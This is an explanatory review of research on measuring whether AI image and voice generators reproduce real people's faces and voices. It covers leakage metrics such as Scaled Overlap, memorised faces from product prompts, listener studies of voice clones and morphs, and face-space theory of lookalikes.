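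The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it could miss a moderate amount. Comparing 11,000 faces with 70,000 portraits makes 770 million pairs. If 1,000 of the faces had each been an outright copy of someone in FFHQ, they would have added only one matching pair in every 770,000, which would barely change a curve drawn over ordinary false match rates.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, included the control that Tinsley and colleagues lacked. They trained a classifier to recognise 8,631 people, only some of whom were in the generator's training data, using photographs the generator had not been trained on. They then generated thousands of faces and used the classifier to find the closest match for each among those people. If a generator had learned nothing about individuals, the people in its training data should come up no more often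 than the rest.

They came up more often when the generator had learned from only a few people. With 880 people in the training data, the test did little better than guessing. But even with 40,000 pictures of 2,000 other people in the training data, the method could still pick out a small group with far more photographs each. This fits what Alper and colleagues found about fame, since famous people have the most photographs on the web.

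In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) later looked for the closest individual pairs. They compared every picture in six synthetic collections with every picture in the matching training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each collection by eye. They found convincing matches in all six. Some generated pictures were small variations on a training photograph, and others showed what looked like the same person in a new pose and light. One of the six, DCFace, had such matches even though its makers had already removed faces that scored too close to the training data.

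Recognition scores alone would overstate the leakage. Nearly every retrieved pair passed a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but such matches are expected even without leakage. Several of the generators were trained on FFHQ, and a face unrelated to its 70,000 people has a 99.9% chance of matching at least one of them at that setting. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel therefore discarded pairs of children, pictures without a face, and pairs that didn't convince a human observer, and kept only the cases on which several observers agreed unanimously. Their examples are strong evidence that leakage happens, but they don't show how often, because nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of pairs.

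### One collection at 0.3% and 97.4%

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested how reliable the usual method is by applying it to nine synthetic collections, with five recognition models and four sets of real photographs. For each synthetic face they found the closest real one, then calculated the share of synthetic faces whose closest match passed the 0.1% threshold. They found the phantom leakage described earlier, with matches even to photographs that the generator had never used.

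Match rates also varied greatly between recognition models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) designed *HyperFace*, a dataset of 10,000 synthetic identities, so that the identities would not be too similar to one another. They started with random faces, pushed their embeddings as far apart as possible while keeping them in the region where real faces lie, and used a diffusion model to generate a face from each embedding. Their own check for leaks was inconclusive because the highest scores again belonged to children. Borsukiewicz and colleagues later compared HyperFace with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that provided some of the generator's training data. At the same nominal false match rate, EdgeFace matched 97.4% of the HyperFace faces to someone in CelebA, while IResNet18 matched 0.3%.

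The base-rate formula suggests that IResNet18's 0.3% is the odd figure. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random face should match about ten of the 10,177 people in CelebA, with about a 1 in 26,000 chance of matching none. EdgeFace's 97.4% is therefore roughly what chance would produce. To get 0.3%, IResNet18 would need a rate of about one in 3.4 million, more than 3,000 times as strict as its labeled 0.1%.

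Yet the same IResNet18, with the same threshold, matched 100% of HyperFace's faces to CASIA-WebFace, which covers 10,572 people, almost the same number as CelebA. A threshold set on one collection of photographs had a very different false match rate on another. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that synthetic faces fitted CelebA worst of all the real sets, and differences in how its photographs look or were prepared may explain the gap. As they point out, a percentage of "leaked" faces from a single model at a single threshold is close to meaningless.

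### Scaled Overlap

Their replacement drops the threshold and uses real people as the baseline. They record each synthetic face's score against the closest real person, then each real person's score against the closest *other* real person in the same collection. If the generator has learned only what faces in general look like, the two sets of scores should be about equally high. Both searches cover the same number of people, so the size of the collection no longer inflates the result.

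To put a number on the comparison, Borsukiewicz and colleagues use Scaled Overlap:

$$SO(S,R)=100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

Here *f*<sub>S</sub> is the distribution of the synthetic faces' closest scores, and *F*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) is the share of real people whose closest score lies below *x*. The result is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest real person than a randomly chosen real person is to theirs. If four real people have closest scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and four synthetic faces have 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60, the synthetic faces score higher than one, two, three and four of the real people. The synthetic score is therefore higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, which gives a Scaled Overlap of 62.5. Two identical distributions give the reference value of 50. Higher values mean that the synthetic faces resemble real people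 more closely than real strangers resemble each other.

To reduce the influence of any single recognition model, the researchers averaged the scores of all five. They calculated the measure for individual images, and then for each person by averaging the embeddings of that person's pictures. As a check, they added real photographs to HyperFace, and the measure rose linearly with the proportion of real photographs.

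Of the 36 comparisons between a synthetic collection and a real one, three came out above 50 for people. All three involved real photographs that had gone into making the synthetic faces. None of the 20 comparisons with unused photographs passed 50, whereas the old method had flagged them freely. Some of the values are as follows:

| Synthetic collection | Real photographs | Used to make it? | Value for people | Value for single images |
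|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | Yes | 38.8 | 21.3 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.0 | 0.2 |

CemiFace's 93.3 means that one of its invented people is nearly always closer to some real person than two real strangers are to each other. Copied photographs are part of the reason. Each CemiFace person has 55 pictures, and the researchers found that the last five were copies of real photographs from WebFace4M, which also supplied the identities used to steer the generator. Without those five, the value for people fell only to about 89, and the value for single images fell to about 49. So the generated pictures look no more like particular photographs than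 one would expect, but together they still depict somebody very close to a real person. Checking only for copied photographs would have missed most of this resemblance.

The results for SFace2 and IDNet have a simpler explanation. Their generators learned each real person in CASIA-WebFace as a separate category, so some of that person's face very likely came through when the generator produced that category. Their values are only moderately above 50, and a single real person dominated the ten nearest photographs for only 6.6% of SFace2 faces and 5.6% of IDNet faces. Most synthetic faces have several real people among their nearest matches, so there is no one person whose identity they could leak.

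A value below 50 is much weaker evidence than a value above it. IDiff-Face scores 47.6 against photographs with no known role in its creation and only 38.8 against the ones its generator learned from, so values in that range don't show where a face came from. Overlap between web collections may account for part of the 47.6. Labelling errors can also raise the standard that synthetic faces have to beat, because one real person listed under two names looks like two nearly identical strangers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore suggest a limit slightly below 50.

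An average can also hide copies of individual people's photographs. Suppose 95% of a collection's pictures have a value of 20 and the other 5% are copies of real photographs, with a value of 100. The overall value is 24, which looks safe. DCFace seems to be a real example of this problem. Its value against CASIA-WebFace is below 50 on both counts, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel easily found leaked faces among its 100 closest pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the closest pairs by hand is still the best way to find particular victims.

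The measure can't settle a dispute like Briony Monroe's, because it requires the training photographs, and developers of the big commercial generators often don't disclose which collections they used.

### Faces that a generator remembers

A generator can also reproduce a real person when the user didn't ask for one. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, typed "blue Unisex T-Shirt" into an image generator and got the face of a real individual. This happens because print-on-demand sites photograph a model in a plain shirt once, then paste thousands of designs onto the same photograph. Training data from the web therefore contains that photograph many times with nearly identical captions, and the generator learns to associate it with the phrase "unisex T-shirt".

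Yarkoni and colleagues tried 108 such product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding words such as "floral" or "galaxy" for variety. At least one memorised picture came from each of 43 phrases, for 67 pictures in all. Most showed products such as rugs and phone cases, but several contained real people whose photographs the team traced to shopping sites. The team also ran 35 short prompts that real users had typed into image generators, chosen because they contained the same phrases, and 15 produced a memorised picture. This sample is too small and selective to give a rate for ordinary use, but the users need not have been looking for a copy.

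The resulting faces aren't replicas in the ordinary sense, because nobody set out to reproduce the clothing model, and they aren't lookalikes, because the generator drew on that person's own photograph. The user will probably think the face is invented. The model agreed to help sell one company's T-shirts, which doesn't amount to agreeing to appear in strangers' pictures for free.

A copy of this sort is easier to prove than a leaked identity because the generator reproduces more than the face. It may also reproduce the pose, haircut or tattoo, and sometimes the background. Two strangers can share a face shape by chance, but they are very unlikely to share a tattoo and a pose as well. Proof is harder when the generator mixes sources. In one picture, the tattoo came from one model's photograph and the hair from another's.

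Newer generators reproduce less memorised material, but Yarkoni and colleagues still got some from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, often in altered form, such as a person in a recognisable pose with other details changed. An existing detection tool classified only about 60% of the pictures correctly, and a method for suppressing memorised content reduced the number of affected phrases from 28 to 22.

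When the user supplies a name, there is a neater test. Alper and colleagues wanted to know whether a generator remembers a named person or makes up a face to suit the name, without looking at the training data or even at a photograph of the person. Their idea is to ask for the same name several times. A remembered person should come out looking much the same each time, whereas an invented one should vary. They generate four faces, compute the embeddings, and measure how far these spread around their average:

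$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar{e}\rVert^2$$

With four faces, the value is 0 if the embeddings are identical and 0.75 if they are at right angles to one another. For made-up names, the generator SDXL-Base averaged 0.58, which corresponds to a similarity score of about 0.23 between the faces. The faces for each name shared little beyond the age, sex and ethnic background that the name suggests. A second measure compares the average face for one name with the average faces for all the others, on the theory that invented faces are generic and resemble each other, while a memorized face is distinct.

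Given a real name and a made-up one, the combined test picked the real name as the one the generator had learned better 86% of the time for SDXL-Base, and 95% of the time for the more famous half of the names. For three other generators, the overall figure was 77 to 79%. Those models tend to produce much the same face whatever the prompt, so a consistent face is weaker evidence that they have learned a particular person's face. A face learned by one generator may also not be learned by another. When asked for Casey Wilson, an American actress, the SDXL models produced faces that scored above 0.37 against her photograph, while the two Flux models stayed below 0.07. Alper and colleagues warn against relying on their test alone for a single name, and it can't distinguish between people with the same name.

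Monroe could run the test on her own name if she knew which generator the makers of Tilly Norwood had used. Four faces that resembled one another and her would be good evidence that the generator had learned what she looks like. Four unrelated faces would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because a generator can learn a face without learning the name, as happened with the people who modelled the T-shirts.

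## When listeners hear two voices as the same person

Whether people heard Scarlett Johansson in Sky, or David Greene in the NotebookLM host, depended partly on how well they knew the real voice, and a similarity score does not measure that familiarity.

### Matching a stranger, recognising a friend

When you hear two clips of unfamiliar voices, you can only judge whether the same person is speaking by comparing the sounds. You can recognize your sister from one clip because you compare it with years of memories. Psychologists often treat these as separate abilities. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* describes early evidence from patients with brain lesions, some of whom had trouble with one task but not the other.

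*A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) counts famous voices and voices learned during an experiment as familiar, along with those of friends. Listeners still make mistakes recognizing familiar voices. They identify famous voices better from longer clips, and worse when the speaker disguises the voice or a filter alters the recording.

Recognizing a voice is harder for strangers than for people who know the speaker, because everyone's voice varies. You probably speak differently to a baby than to an adult, for example. In *Flexible voices*, Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which people who had never seen a television show sorted 30 clips from it, each about three seconds long, by speaker. They made more piles than there were speakers. In *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*,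 strangers also put different speakers in the same pile, while people who knew the speakers did well.

Knowing the accent also helps listeners judge which clips come from the same person. In *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) used clips from the comedy *Derry Girls*, whose characters have a Northern Irish accent. People who knew the show and people who knew the accent both sorted the clips more accurately, but knowing the characters made the larger and more consistent difference.

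One explanation, from *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, is that we remember a familiar voice as a range that covers the speaker's usual variation, so we still recognise a friend who has a cold. Someone who doesn't know the voice has only one clip and has to guess whether a difference means the same person on another day or a different person. Strangers' judgments still have some value, since the listeners in that study coped with impersonators and singers better than the researchers had expected.

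### What 1,290 listeners answered

For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether two clips came from the same speaker and collected 124,876 answers. The next largest collection they list has 29,760. The speakers were 100 American public figures, in 20 groups of five matched by gender, approximate age and broad variety of English, such as Southern or New York City English. Each speaker had one fixed reference clip, which listeners compared with 98 other clips. The real clips came from interviews and podcasts. Sonic 3, a commercial speech generator from Cartesia, produced the clones and the morphs, which are voices mixed from two speakers. Whenever the second clip involved a different speaker, that person came from the same group of five.

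| Second clip | Pairs | Answers of "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 91% |
| Another recording of the same speaker | 400 | 69% |
| Clone of the same speaker | 400 | 59% |
| Recording of a different speaker | 400 | 26% |
| Clone of a different speaker | 400 | 27% |
| Morph of the speaker and somebody else | 8,100 | 38% |

Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be different people 41% of the time. They gave the same answer 31% of the time when both clips were real recordings of one person, so most of the 41% comes from the ordinary difficulty of recognising a stranger's voice across two recordings. The two figures are closely comparable because Tang and Groh made each clone from the same recording they used in the matching real pair. Cloning therefore added about ten percentage points, and some of that may be due to the clones reading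 out random sentences from podcasts.

Listeners also answered "same" 26% of the time when the recordings came from different people, who had not been chosen for sounding alike. A voice that matches only in sex, age and accent will apparently get about a quarter of such answers, so a survey offered as evidence of resemblance would have to show a higher rate. In 46 of the 400 pairs of real recordings from different people, most listeners thought they were hearing one person, so natural soundalikes are common enough to turn up by chance in groups of five.

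A single stranger's opinion is therefore weak evidence. A "same" answer was about 2.7 times as likely when the clips came from one person as when they came from two. If the chances were even beforehand, one "same" answer raises the probability that the clips came from one person to about 73%.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, got much clearer results. Their median listener matched a clone to its source in 83% of trials, matched two real clips of one person every time, and mistook two different people for one in only 11%. Their speakers were 220 ordinary people who recorded themselves through a web application, so two clips of one person probably shared a microphone and a room, which would help listeners match one speaker's clips and tell two speakers apart. The clones also came from a different company, ElevenLabs. How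 often people accept clones therefore depends heavily on the recordings, but in both experiments listeners accepted clones less often than real clips of the same person.

Barrington and colleagues also tried to make their different speakers hard to tell apart by pairing each one with the person whose embedding was closest. These pairs scored 0.6 on average, about what the forensic company found for Greene and the NotebookLM host, although the company's models may have used a different scale. Listeners still rarely took the pairs for one person. The closest match a recognition model can find among 220 people may not sound like the same person to a listener, though differences between microphones may have given some pairs away.

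### Voices mixed from two people

Morphs are the nearest laboratory case of a lookalike, because a morph belongs to nobody but resembles a real person to a controlled degree. The software takes the embeddings of two cloned voices, *A* and *B*, and generates speech from a weighted average:

$$v = sA + (1-s)B$$

The result is a clone of the first speaker when *s* is 1 and of the second when *s* is 0. Tang and Groh drew the weights at random and asked listeners to compare each morph with a real recording of speaker *A*.

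| Weight on speaker *A* | Answers of "same" |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 24% |
| 46 to 55% | 37% |
| 91 to 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 55% |

The share of "same person" answers rises gradually with *A*'s weight in the blend, without a sudden jump. An equal mix gets 37%, 13 points more than a voice that is almost entirely the other speaker's. In theory, many recognition systems would match an equal mix to both speakers, though most strangers would say it was neither. Still, each speaker in a pair took a turn as *A*, so the 37% applies to both, and both could have grounds to complain about the same voice.

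The percentage of "same" answers ranged from 0% to 100% across individual morphs, partly by chance because each morph had only about ten answers. Morphs are also an imperfect comparison for lookalikes, because a morph contains a known share of a real person's clone, whereas a voice generated from a written description may contain none and still remind people of someone.

Tang and Groh ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the public disputes. They paired ten other public figures with soundalikes who were also public figures, and had 152 new listeners judge 60 pairs of clips. They used the answers to check how well recognition models predict perception, but the sample was only big enough to show large differences between models. They have released the answers, so someone could work out how often listeners mistook the soundalike for the real person.

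### How well scores predict the answers

Listeners disagree with one another, so even a perfect model could not predict their recorded answers exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score that this disagreement allows. To estimate it, Tang and Groh split the listeners into two random halves, calculated the share of "same" answers for each pair of clips in each half, and measured the correlation *r* between the two sets of shares. Half the listeners give a noisier result than all of them, so a standard formula adjusts for the full number:

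$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The correlation of about 0.54 between the halves means that a model that knew what an unlimited crowd would say could explain at most 70.5% of the variation in these answers. Resemblyzer, the best of eleven models, had a correlation of 0.656 with the answers, so it explained 43% of the variation, or 61% of that maximum. It also agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, more often than 72% of individual listeners did.

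The 61% covers every kind of pair, including the many in which the second voice is wholly or partly the first speaker's. A dispute over a lookalike depends on the narrower question of which different people sound alike. Among the 400 pairs of real recordings from different people, Resemblyzer's correlation with listeners' judgments was 0.52. It explained 27% of the variation in those judgments, about a third of the 85% that any model could have explained. ECAPA-TDNN, a popular and far more accurate recognition model, explained about a sixth of that 85%.

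A model's accuracy at recognising speakers was a poor guide to how well it agreed with listeners. Engineers often measure this accuracy by the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On real recordings, four of the models had rates between 1.5% and 1.9%. Resemblyzer's rate was 12%, but it agreed with listeners as well as any of them.

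The gap is wider in a test of which speakers sound alike. Tang and Groh ranked pairs of different speakers by how often listeners confused them and by model score, then compared the two rankings. Resemblyzer and x-vector, the two least accurate of the six models trained on speaker labels, had the highest rank correlations, at 0.54 and 0.48. The other four reached only 0.34 to 0.39. Four models trained without speaker labels did just as well as those four, despite error rates of 26 to 32%.

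Training may explain this, because all four accurate models used a training objective that forces a margin between different speakers, and Resemblyzer and x-vector didn't. The margin is useful in a bank's login system, but it may reduce the differences in resemblance between strangers even more than ordinary recognition training does. Tang and Groh didn't test this explanation, and the two groups of models differ in other ways.

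They did find that scores are a poorer guide to what listeners hear in synthetic speech. They fitted a line relating scores to listeners' answers on real recordings, then applied it to clones and morphs. For all eleven models, listeners said "same" to high-scoring synthetic pairs less often than the line predicted. The tests so far have mainly used Cartesia's software, but if the result holds for other speech generators, Greene's scores against the NotebookLM host would overstate how many people hear him in it.

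The ten most active of the 1,290 listeners gave 30% of all answers, though leaving them out didn't change the ranking of the models. In 78% of trials, the listener failed to pick the reference speaker's name from a list of four. Some of the correct picks must have been guesses, so the results describe how people judge unfamiliar voices far more than familiar ones.

### What an embedding leaves out

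Tang and Groh reweighted the numbers in voice embeddings to better match listeners' judgments, but this barely helped the models trained on speaker labels. Either 100 speakers were too few to learn the weights from, or the embeddings lack some of what people listen for.

There is good evidence that they lack it. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) measured features such as pitch and speaking speed directly from recordings, then tried to predict them from the embeddings of seven recognition models. They could predict the steady features of a voice well, including average pitch and several measures of timbre, but did badly with speaking speed, the length of individual sounds, and how much a speaker's pitch and loudness vary. A recognition model only has to learn enough to tell its training speakers apart,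 and timbre and pitch range are mostly enough for that.

Embeddings also capture things unrelated to the speaker, such as clip length and background noise. Carbonneau and colleagues divided each speaker's clips into two groups and checked whether models could tell the groups apart. The error rate should be 50%, which is chance, and random groups gave about that. Putting the short clips in one group and the long ones in the other lowered the error to between 30% and 39%, and adding moderate background noise to one group lowered it to between 15% and 38%.

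Resemblyzer failed worst. A common audio filter changes the balance of high and low tones without changing whom people hear, but it cut Resemblyzer's error to 7% when it boosted the high tones and to 1% when it reduced them. So the model closest to human listeners in one experiment treated a filtered clip of a speaker as almost a different person in another. Matching the tonal balance of the clips beforehand brought the error back to 50%. Anyone comparing a radio archive with an AI podcast would need to do the same.

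The words spoken matter too. Stanton and colleagues found that embeddings of one synthetic speaker reading two different sets of texts were 0.15 apart on average. In the same experiments, the typical speaker was only 0.20 from its nearest neighbour.

### Measuring rhythm

To capture some of the missing information, Carbonneau and colleagues proposed U3D, short for Unit Duration Distribution Distance. It compares how long two speakers hold different kinds of sound. A speech model first cuts each recording into small units, and a clustering program sorts these into groups that roughly correspond to vowels, nasals, silences and so on. For each group, U3D collects the durations from each speaker and measures how far apart the two collections are, using the Wasserstein distance:

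$$W(P,Q)=\int_0^\infty \left|F_P(t)-F_Q(t)\right|\,dt$$

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of a speaker's sounds in that group that last no longer than *t*. The distance is the average amount by which you have to stretch or shorten one speaker's sounds to match the other's. If one person's pauses last 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds and another's last 250, 300 and 500, the differences are 50, 0 and 100, so the distance is their average, 50 milliseconds. The overall U3D figure is the average of the distances across all groups.

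In a test on 42 English speakers, 24 of them non-native, the average U3D was 2.2 between two halves of one person's recordings and 21.5 between random pairs of people. It was 18.4 between each person and the one with the most similar syllable rate, so two people who speak at similar speeds can have very different rhythms. But about two thirds of that 18.4 comes from the silences, and the recordings were of people reading prompts aloud. A person's pauses in conversation may vary much more from one occasion to the next.

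U3D could compare Greene's pauses with the NotebookLM host's, though it ignores filler words and the rise and fall of pitch.

### Accents and their clones

Scores can also miss a speaker's accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They measured the distance between each speaker's recordings and clones in five recognition models. The accented speakers were further from their clones in all five, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

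But recordings of one accented speaker were also further from each other. The researchers therefore subtracted each speaker's own variation:

$$\Delta = \bar d_{\text{original–clone}} - \bar d_{\text{original–original}}$$

In ECAPA-TDNN, for example, the average distance to the clone was 0.416 for standard speakers and 0.491 for accented ones. After the subtraction, the distances were 0.079 and 0.074. The gap disappeared in all the other models too, so by this measure the systems cloned both groups equally well.

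When the team played the same material to native Mandarin speakers, the listeners disagreed, rating the accented clones as less like their originals. The analysis covered 67 listeners and excluded anyone from the accented speakers' dialect region. For two of the three systems, the odds of a higher rating were more than three times as great for standard speakers. ElevenLabs, the third, showed no reliable difference between the groups, and its clones got lower ratings for both. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers.

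The likely explanation is that cloning smooths out an accent, which makes the speech clearer but less like the speaker. The study can't fully establish this, because the accented recordings were of conversational speech and the standard ones were made for speech synthesis, so some of the difference may come from casual as opposed to careful speech. Either way, listeners heard a gap that did not appear in the embeddings.

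### The speaker's own ear, and the family's

In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to judge morphs of their own voices. Each participant read two sentences aloud, and Cartesia's software cloned the voice and mixed it, in steps of 1%, with the voice of a stranger of the same gender and a similar age. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each clip sounded like them. On average, the rating dropped below the midpoint of 4 once the mix contained about 35% of the stranger's voice.

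The 35% threshold mainly reflects how unconvincing the clones were to the people whose voices they copied. Participants rated real recordings of themselves 6.74 but the unmixed clone only 4.36, so most of the drop from 6.74 to 4 happened before any of the stranger's voice was mixed in. With a better clone, it would probably have taken much more mixing to bring the rating down to 4.

Many participants cited intonation and word stress to explain their ratings. One heard "another voice, possibly me, but with different intonation." Some noticed that the synthetic voices spoke faster, and the synthetic clips were about a fifth shorter than the recordings. Embeddings capture intonation, stress and speed worse than other features of a voice. Embedding distances had almost no correlation with when a participant stopped recognising the voice, although that analysis covered only 17 people and could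 easily have missed a moderate effect.

Speakers are unusual judges of their own voices because they normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull. Recordings lack this bone-conducted sound, and one participant said the voice in their head sounded deeper. Shimizu and colleagues cite research in which people recognised their own voices less accurately than other people's. Greene has presumably had far more practice than most people, after decades of hearing himself on air.

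Friends and relatives, unlike strangers, know a speaker's voice in many moods. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a clone good enough to fool strangers may not convince someone who knows the speaker well. This is a prediction, because the experiments used only unfamiliar voices. It fits what is known about memory for voices, but familiarity could also make people easier to fool. Someone used to hearing a friend tired, hoarse or on a bad line might accept a soundalike that a stranger comparing two clips would reject.

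A panel of strangers can't settle whether Greene's colleagues were right to hear him in the host, because the strangers would mainly compare timbre and pitch, while the colleagues may have recognised his timing. If 31% of the panel said the voices belonged to different people, that wouldn't mean much either, because listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment gave that answer 31% of the time when they heard two real recordings of one person.

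The questions put to people who know a voice also matter, because they may recognise a clone as the right person and still find that it sounds wrong. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, cloned the voices of 26 patients in Bengaluru before surgery for tongue cancer, then had patients and relatives rate the results. Both groups gave their highest ratings to questions about identity and authenticity, such as whether they would recognise the voice as the patient's. They were more reserved about whether it sounded natural and how it made them feel.

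The team also scored each clone with three recognition models. One patient's clone got 0.83, 0.96 and 0.50 against the same patient's recordings, so they interpreted scores by comparing them with the patient's own variation and with other patients' voices. The relatives had no such comparison. They knew whose voice they were hearing and did not rate a stranger's clone. A fairer test would mix the voice being tested with others of the same sex, age and accent, play them to people who know the speaker, and ask who, if anyone, each voice reminds them of.

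## When viewers see two faces as the same person

A face can remind you of someone even when most of its features don't match. Cartoonists rely on this when they draw a politician as little more than a nose and eyebrows. In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed a model that helps explain why a few features can be enough.

### Faces as distances from an average

Valentine suggested that people store the faces they know as points in a "face space", where similar faces lie close together. In the version most useful for lookalikes, the centre is the average of the faces a person has seen, and each face is located by its distance and direction from that average. Each dimension is a way faces vary, which could be specific, such as the distance from the eyes to the mouth, or general, such as age. *Face Adaptation and Face Priming as Tools for Getting Insights* cites one estimate of 15 to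 22 dimensions, though other researchers put the number much higher.

Valentine's model assumes that faces follow a bell curve along each dimension, as *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences* explains. Faces therefore crowd together near the average, and an unusual face, which lies further out, has few neighbours that people could confuse it with. The average depends on whose faces a viewer has seen, so two viewers may disagree about which faces are unusual.

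Nora Voss, an invented actress, has widely spaced eyes and very thick eyebrows but an otherwise ordinary face. The table compares six of her traits with those of two generated faces, in standard deviations from the average.

| Trait | Nora Voss | Face that keeps her unusual traits | Face that keeps her ordinary traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye spacing | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Eyebrow thickness | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
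| Nose length | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Mouth width | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Jaw width | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Lip thickness | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Both generated faces are a straight-line distance of 2 from Voss, because one changes four traits by 1 each and the other changes two traits by 1.6 and 1.2. But if the traits are independent, only about one person in 770 comes within half a standard deviation of Voss on both eye spacing and eyebrows, while about one in 55 comes that close on all four of the other traits. People know around 5,000 faces on average, according to *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*. A typical viewer would therefore know six or seven people with eyes and eyebrows like Voss's, and about 90 who share her nose, mouth, jaw and lips. The face with the unusual traits could remind the viewer of far fewer people.

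Cosine similarity would give the wrong face the higher score in this example. Measured from the average face, the face with Voss's unusual traits scores 0.83 against her and the other scores 0.96, because toning down her eyes and eyebrows shortens the arrow without turning it much. Recognition models don't have a separate number for eyebrows, so they could score either face higher. Still, the example shows that a sensible-looking formula can fail to measure what makes a person recognisable.

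### Caricatures and blends

Face space also gives a simple recipe for a caricature. If *m* is the average face and *f* is somebody's face, then

$$c = m + k\,(f-m)$$

is the face itself when *k* is 1 and the average face when *k* is 0. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever sets the person apart. A long nose gets longer and close-set eyes get closer, to use the examples in *Caricaturing faces to improve identity recognition in low vision simulations*. A value of −1 produces the "anti-face", which departs from the average by the same amount in the opposite direction.

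Researchers disagree about whether caricatures are easier to recognise. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* reports that exaggerating the shape of unfamiliar faces improved people's performance, but caricaturing familiar ones did not. *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* describes earlier research in which the benefit disappeared for relatively unfamiliar faces. Viewing time may explain part of the conflict, because caricatures may help people recognise a familiar face mainly when they see it briefly, and participants in the first experiment had plenty of time.

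The earlier research also found that the better people knew a face, the more caricatured the picture they chose as its best likeness. So a generated face can resemble someone without having their exact proportions, and may even look more like them to their friends if it exaggerates their features.

An atypical face also dominates an equal blend with a more typical one, according to *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*. The proposed reason is that few other faces lie near the atypical face in face space, so a point halfway between the two still looks like it. An equal blend of Nora Voss and a more typical-looking actress would therefore probably remind people of Voss, even though in theory the blend's embedding scores 0.71 against both women. The other actress might never learn that anyone had used her photographs.

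### People who know the face

As with voices, viewers' accuracy depends on whether they know the person. The average person makes errors 20 to 30% of the time when comparing photographs of strangers, according to Towler, Dunn and colleagues in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023). Merino and colleagues describe an easier test, with sharp, front-facing pictures taken in a single session, in which 300 untrained people averaged 89.9% accuracy. They still judged 12% of the pairs showing two different people to be the same person.

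Familiarity seems to change where a face sits in face space. A face and its anti-face are equally far from the average, so they should look equally typical, as Faerber, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space*. But in an experiment reported in *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, people rated well-known international celebrities as less typical than their anti-faces. There was no such difference for Austrian celebrities, whom the viewers did not know. The proposed explanation is that a familiar face takes up more of the space, which makes it easier to tell apart from its neighbours.

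Face recognition software mixes up twins whom their parents rarely confuse. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) quotes a report by NIST, the US standards institute, that found high false match rates even for same-sex fraternal twins.

Someone who knows Briony Monroe well should therefore notice small differences between her and Tilly Norwood that a stranger would miss, so when a colleague sees the likeness, it is stronger evidence than when a stranger does. But a colleague will also think of Monroe sooner than of a less familiar actress who might look just as much like Norwood.

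### Which features viewers go by

Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, measured which features affect people's sense of similarity. They took photographs of 120 people, 80 of them White and 40 Asian, and used editing software to make two altered versions of each picture. Each version changed between 3 and 15 of 20 attributes, such as lip colour, jaw width or forehead height, by random amounts. Participants saw the original with both versions and chose the one that looked more like it. Seventy-eight people compared whole faces, and another 611 compared one attribute at a time, ignoring the rest of the face.

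The researchers then fitted a statistical model that adds up how much each attribute influenced people's choices, separately for viewers who shared the ethnic group of the person in the picture and for those who didn't. The table shows the attributes that mattered most, and a few that mattered much more to one set of viewers than to the other.

| Attribute | Share of influence, own-group viewers | Share of influence, other-group viewers |
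|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| Face height relative to width | 15.9% | 9.8% |
| Forehead height | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Eye size | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Eye shape | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| Eye spacing | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Skin texture | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Skin colour | 1.5% | 7.0% |

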